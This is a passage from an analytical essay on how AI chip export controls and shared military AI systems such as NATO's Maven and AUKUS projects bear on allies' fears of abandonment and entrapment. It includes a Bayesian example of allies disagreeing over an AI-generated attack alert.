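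Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs told committees of the European Parliament that the decision was arbitrary and had no substantive basis. EU members apply a common export control law to goods with military uses, so treating them differently looks odd, but national authorities enforce that law and may not do it equally well. The second criterion also leaves room to judge whose interests are close to America's, which is partly a judgement about allies.

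### What replaced the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The diplomatic reason suggests that allied complaints had some influence, though American industry had complained too.

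The formal rescission came 18 months later, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rescinding rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule and restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. The stated reason is the risk that the chips will be diverted to China.

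Exporters anywhere also need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the requirement is meant to stop Chinese firms from remotely using chips they cannot import.

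The five newly named countries include no NATO or EU members, the group that protested most loudly in 2025, but they do include Thailand, an American treaty ally. Two very different administrations have now restricted chip sales to some allies and cited diversion as a reason, which supports the smuggling explanation. The exception for American buyers suggests that commercial advantage also matters.

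### Were the Dutch left exposed over Nexperia?

Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech. In December 2024, the United States added Wingtech to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, describes what happened next.

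| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The US affiliates rule extends the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by a listed one, including Nexperia |
| End of September | The Dutch government takes control of Nexperia's Dutch operations under a Cold War emergency law |
| October | China bans exports of Nexperia chips from its territory; by late in the month Volvo and Volkswagen are warning of factory closures |
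| About the end of October | Presidents Trump and Xi agree a one-year truce, which delays the affiliates rule for a year |
| 1 November | China says it will ease the ban |

The ban hurt because more than 70% of Nexperia's chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but court documents show that Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed its Chinese chief executive. Tan compares American officials' presentation of the coming rule to a ransom note. If the pressure mattered, the Dutch went along with an American policy, faced Chinese retaliation for about a month with no joint response from their allies, and then saw Washington postpone the policy in its own deal with Beijing.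 This resembles the earlier invented example in which an ally suffers for supporting its partner and gets no loyalty in return.

The comparison is imperfect, since the truce also restarted chip shipments. If the United States had abandoned the Dutch completely, it would have left them to settle with China alone. The Dutch might also have acted against Nexperia's management anyway.

There is no sign that the United States broke a specific promise, so this was not abandonment in the narrow sense. It is a stronger case of abandonment in the wider sense than the Diffusion Rule, because the Netherlands was in an actual dispute with China, caused at least partly by American policy, and had reason to expect help. The Dutch were exposed for a few weeks, and what relief they got depended on a deal between two other governments.

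### Selling chips to China

In Snyder's account, conciliating an adversary can alarm allies. The clearest recent candidate for such conciliation is a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, American officials by default refused licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. They now consider each application separately. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 21,000, about a third more than an H100. Sales of each product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and independent laboratories must test the chips first.

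The Polish limit never took effect and Chinese buyers still need a licence each time, so it would be misleading to say that China now had better access than Poland. But Tan argues that the change is unfair to allies. Manufacturers need ASML's EUV machines to make the H200, and the Netherlands bore a considerable cost by giving up sales of those machines to China. When Washington allows sales to China of chips made with the same technology, the allies' sacrifice looks one-sided. Tan expects allies to stop cooperating eventually.

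Tan's worry differs from Snyder's. Tan suggests that the United States keeps changing rules that others have made sacrifices to follow, not that it might go over to China's side. The Dutch have kept their own controls since the change, which is weak evidence that they are not seriously alarmed. The January rule's stated purpose is also American leadership in AI, and a government may want its companies to sell chips to a rival without wanting better relations with that rival.

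US conciliation of China can also help allies. In Snyder's theory it lowers their risk of entrapment, and the 2025 truce reduced the pressure on Dutch and German factories. An ally caught between the two powers might reasonably prefer that the United States bargain with China rather than always stand firm, provided the ally hears about the bargain beforehand.

### Telling fear from grievance

The excluded governments complained and lobbied, as either an ally afraid of abandonment or an annoyed customer would. The distinctions below follow from Snyder's argument, though he did not draw them.

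| Response | Points to fear of abandonment if | Points to a trade grievance if |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | The ally offers troops, arms purchases or matching controls in return for better treatment | It argues about markets and technical standards, and stops when it can buy again |
| Buying elsewhere | It pays more for non-American chips even when American ones are available | It buys them only while the limit lasts |
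| Building domestic capacity | It tries to replace American technology, and continues after the limit ends | It builds only what the limit keeps it from buying |

Most of the lobbying in early 2025 looks like a trade grievance. The Commission and the Baltic ministers made arguments about markets, and the Polish government argued mainly that it met the standards. In a reply published by the Sejm, Poland's lower house, a ministry described a mature cybersecurity system whose teams worked closely with American ones. PTI's letter fits the first column better, though in it PTI cited arms purchases Poland had already made and did not offer new ones.

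There is little evidence on whether allies would buy elsewhere. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) relayed a warning from industry experts that the restrictions might push countries toward Chinese suppliers. People who want a limit lifted have reason to give such warnings whether or not they believe them. Buying elsewhere is also a poor test of abandonment for an ally as exposed as Poland, which might stay with American suppliers precisely because it feared offending its protector.

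Poland did have plans for domestic computing capacity. In a letter to parliament in February 2025, Standerski (2025) described an AI computing centre in Kraków, about 200 million złoty for further centres in the 2026 budget, and a €10 million contribution to a supercomputer in Finland. He presented these as part of a general AI policy. Such centres mostly run on American-designed chips, so they would not protect Poland from another American limit. If Poland had spent heavily on replacing those chips after May 2025, when it could again buy as many as it liked, a trade grievance would not explain the spending well.

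## Could military AI leave allies behind or draw them into a conflict?

An ally with all the chips it wants can still fall behind in military AI, because the software also needs data, trained staff and access to other countries' networks. If it does fall behind, it may be unable to fight at its partners' speed and may fear that they will plan without it. Such exclusion is close to what Snyder meant by abandonment. An ally that joins a shared system relies on a partner's data, models and advice about targets, and may have only hours to object before the partner acts. This dependence can lead to entrapment, but also to abandonment if the partner withdraws the system.

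### Haves and have-nots

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) described both problems five years before NATO bought its first AI-enabled command system. Lin-Greenberg expected AI to divide alliances into "haves" and "have-nots", with the haves doing more of the fighting and resenting it. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, a few allies similarly carried out most of the campaign because many members had few precision-guided weapons or lacked the training to use them.

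Sharing data is hard even among close allies. Intelligence services usually give each other finished reports, which leave out technical details about the source. A military AI system needs raw images and signals in far larger quantities, and these can reveal what a country's sensors can and cannot detect. The recipient may also use the data for its own purposes. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence shared for the fight against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria. An enemy could also plant false data in the worst-protected member's files and mislead every ally that uses them.

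AI also gives allies less time to agree on a response. Lin-Greenberg compares this with the late 1970s, when NATO cut its estimate of how long the Soviet bloc needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14, which left allied governments four days instead of a week to decide how to respond. NATO gave its commanders more authority to order defensive measures without political approval. Lin-Greenberg suggests doing the same in response to AI, but acknowledges that junior commanders might then use force in ways their governments don't want. This could increase the risk of entrapment, because governments can't refuse a decision they have already delegated.

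Some of this has changed since 2020. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that general-purpose AI models have made military AI easier for smaller states to adopt, because they can license a model instead of building one. That weakens the prediction about have-nots, but states that license models depend on their suppliers.

### What NATO and AUKUS share

NATO completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement from its communications agency, NCIA. American commands around the world already used Maven heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), so the purchase brought NATO's headquarters closer to American practice. AIN.UA's *NATO acquires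 the Palantir military AI system* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Maven lets 20 to 50 soldiers do analysis that once took hundreds or thousands.

Earlier that month, the United States had suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, which gave Europeans a new reason to worry about relying on American help. But NATO had set out its requirement six months before, so we can't infer much from the timing.

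Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the AUKUS security partnership in 2021. It is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but it also has an advanced technology programme. In an April 2023 trial in England, the three countries used drones and ground vehicles together to find and track military targets, and they exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight. That December, their defence ministers announced plans to run common algorithms on P-8A patrol aircraft to analyse data from each country's sonobuoys (floating sensors that listen for submarines).

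| | Maven Smart System NATO | AUKUS work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets, plan operations and decide faster | Lets the partners exchange AI models and analyse one another's sensor data |
| Who can use it | Headquarters of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations | The three member countries |
| Who authorises force | NATO members by consensus for joint operations; each government for its own forces | Each government separately |
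| Main gaps | Members lack common rules for sharing data, and some have stayed out | Other US allies are outside the group |

NATO installed Maven quickly. Janes (2026) reported in March that the headquarters in Brunssum, the Netherlands, already had it and that the one in Norfolk, Virginia, would start in April or May. In June NATO declared the system ready for regular use throughout its structures, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

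Data sharing has progressed more slowly than software. In May 2026 NATO's 32 members were still sharing commercial data through exceptions and workarounds, according to a NATO official in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026). In November NATO (2026) and the US Space Force announced a marketplace for commercial space data and services. Buying data together avoids part of the problem, because no government has to reveal what its own satellites can see, but it doesn't help allies share secret intelligence.

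American secrecy is a large part of that problem. Byman, Park and their colleagues spoke to more than 100 officials and experts between June 2024 and March 2025 for the CSIS report *Improving U.S. Cooperation with Allies and Partners*. They found that the United States marks too much intelligence as closed to foreigners, although it has good reason to fear leaks and spies in allied governments. Some Asian governments complained that AUKUS and similar groups left them behind.

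These complaints show that exclusion worries allies, but they concern AUKUS as a whole, not its AI projects. Fear of espionage may also explain much of the exclusion, so even a loyal ally could be left out if its security were weak. Fear of smuggling may similarly explain the limits on chip sales to Poland.

### Relying on Palantir

France and Germany opted out of NATO's Maven, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Neither country lacks the means to adopt military AI. Lin-Greenberg used Germany as an example of a country with the necessary money, companies and institutions, so its decision to opt out looks political.

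In July 2026, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to develop a European digital system for defence, starting from Arcadia, France's own military AI platform, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. By September, German officials feared that Arcadia would only replace dependence on the United States with dependence on France, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*.

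Germany now has a shortlist of European systems that does not include Palantir. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that none of the systems would match Palantir's capabilities, but that they should be able to do about 80% of what is needed within a year. According to the same Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, France plans to have Arcadia ready for field use by mid-2027. The Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants a European alternative within two years.

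Germany is prepared to accept weaker software to keep control of its data, even though nobody has cut it off from Maven. This fits fear of abandonment better than a trade grievance. But Germany's worry about France suggests it dislikes depending on any foreign supplier. German firms also stand to win the contracts, and one of them, Helsing, unveiled its own military intelligence software in November.

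The fear became more concrete on 13 October 2026, when Kyiv accused Washington of slowing its access to Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. Elon Musk said that the US military decides the limits, and President Trump denied responsibility. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, then said that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven, as Fox and Lion reported. Mosley has an obvious interest in saying so, and even if he is right, a supplier could still do harm by withholding updates, engineers or American satellite data.

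A country can reduce its dependence by building its own system, but this risks widening the gap with its partners. The head of the German army, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, has asked whether different platforms will be able to work together, according to InternetUA. If France, Germany and the Netherlands each choose separate software, Washington may find it harder both to abandon them and to fight alongside them.

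### A disputed alert

Suppose a shared system combines satellite images, intercepted signals and commercial data, and predicts that a hostile state will launch hundreds of drones at an eastern ally in about six hours. The eastern ally wants to strike the launch sites first, but a western ally doubts the data.

The two could disagree even if both trusted the software equally. Let the system detect 90% of real attack preparations and raise a false alarm in 1% of cases where no attack is coming. Before the alert, the eastern ally thought there was a 10% chance of an attack, while the western ally thought there was a 1% chance. By Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier estimate with new evidence, they should now believe:

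| | Chance of attack before the alert | Real attack and alert | No attack but alert | Chance of attack after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern ally | 10% | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | 0.09 ÷ 0.099 = 91% |
| Western ally | 1% | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 0.009 ÷ 0.0189 = 48% |

One government is nearly certain, while the other thinks the odds are about even. More accurate software would narrow this gap, but in a crisis nobody would know the error rates well, because surprise attacks are too rare to provide many test cases. The western ally might also suspect that the enemy had planted decoys.

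It can still decline at several points:

| Point | What the western ally can do | What makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before any crisis | Refuse to let commanders act without its approval | Slower rules could cost lives in a real attack |
| When the alert arrives | Ask for the underlying data and have its own analysts check | It has six hours, and partners may not reveal their sources |
| In NATO's council | Block a joint strike | The eastern ally can strike alone |
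| When the strike begins | Withhold its aircraft, bases and airspace | Its data may already have helped locate the targets |
| If the enemy retaliates | Choose what help to send | The enemy may hit its territory too |

NATO's treaty protects the last of these choices. It commits each member to help an ally under attack with "such action as it deems necessary", which need not be military. The software therefore doesn't remove any legal right to refuse, but it does shorten the time for checking and debate. It may also involve a country in a strike its government never approved, if that country's data helped find the targets.

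How much this matters depends on the rules governments adopt beforehand. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends that NATO delegate command authority in advance for very fast crises, to avoid both escalation and paralysis. Allies could delegate authority to shoot down incoming drones but not to hit launch sites in another country. NATO considered advance permission to intercept ballistic missiles, because a missile would arrive before politicians could meet. If governments delegated only this kind of defensive authority, speed would be much less likely to entrap allies.

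In this example, the western ally could survive the eastern ally's defeat, and might well stay out if it had a day to check the images. This differs from chain-ganging, where the western ally could not survive that defeat, so more time or better data would not change its choice. If the eastern ally struck on a false alarm and the western ally had to fight in the resulting war, that would be entrapment. It would be entanglement if the eastern ally waited, the attack came and the western ally fought because of its treaty commitment.

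AI could still make chain-ganging more likely if governments came to think that whoever struck first with AI-guided weapons would win quickly. They might then feel they had to join an ally's war at once. This extends the argument of Christensen and Jack Snyder, who did not write about AI.

### Can allies still say no?

Allies have refused to take part in operations even when they shared the equipment. When NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, Germany withdrew its crew members from the alliance's jointly owned radar aircraft over the Mediterranean. Governments also attach caveats to the forces they lend NATO, limiting where the troops may go or what they may do. A government could in principle withdraw or restrict its data in the same way, but a partner would keep what it had already learned from that data.

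Shared software might restrain a reckless ally. In the invented crisis, western analysts might spot the decoys and persuade the eastern government to wait, whereas that government might have attacked out of fear if it had only its own radar. If an ally needs American data to find targets, Washington has one more kind of support it can withhold, and the ally must take that into account. Persuasion works only if the allies believe they are all seeing the same evidence, though. Byman and Park report that allies often fear manipulation and point to selective American intelligence sharing.

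The experimental evidence is limited. RAND researchers ran a wargame about a crisis in East Asia and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. The game also involved weapons acting on their own, not software advising a headquarters.

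Experts at Kunertova's workshop in Washington ranked possible responses to a hypothetical mass drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by kinetic strikes. Kunertova concludes that physical damage and casualties will drive escalation more than whether a weapon uses AI. If so, the western ally should worry most about what its partner wants to hit. However, the experts ranked responses by how escalatory they seemed, and the exercise did not test whether allies would agree that an attack was coming.

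Public opinion might make some allies slower to act on an alert. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13% of people in Japan and 17% in South Korea trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States, 40% in Poland and 43% in Turkey. In another survey, 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. These figures are old, and they measure citizens' opinions rather than how ministers or generals would act with six hours to decide.

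There appears to be no direct evidence that AI has drawn an ally into a war it wanted to avoid. The United States used Maven in its war with Iran in 2026, and Ukraine uses it widely against Russia, but no public record shows that sharing the software brought another government into either war. NATO has had its own version for less than two years, and records of how its members decide in a crisis are mostly secret, so a case could exist without outsiders knowing.
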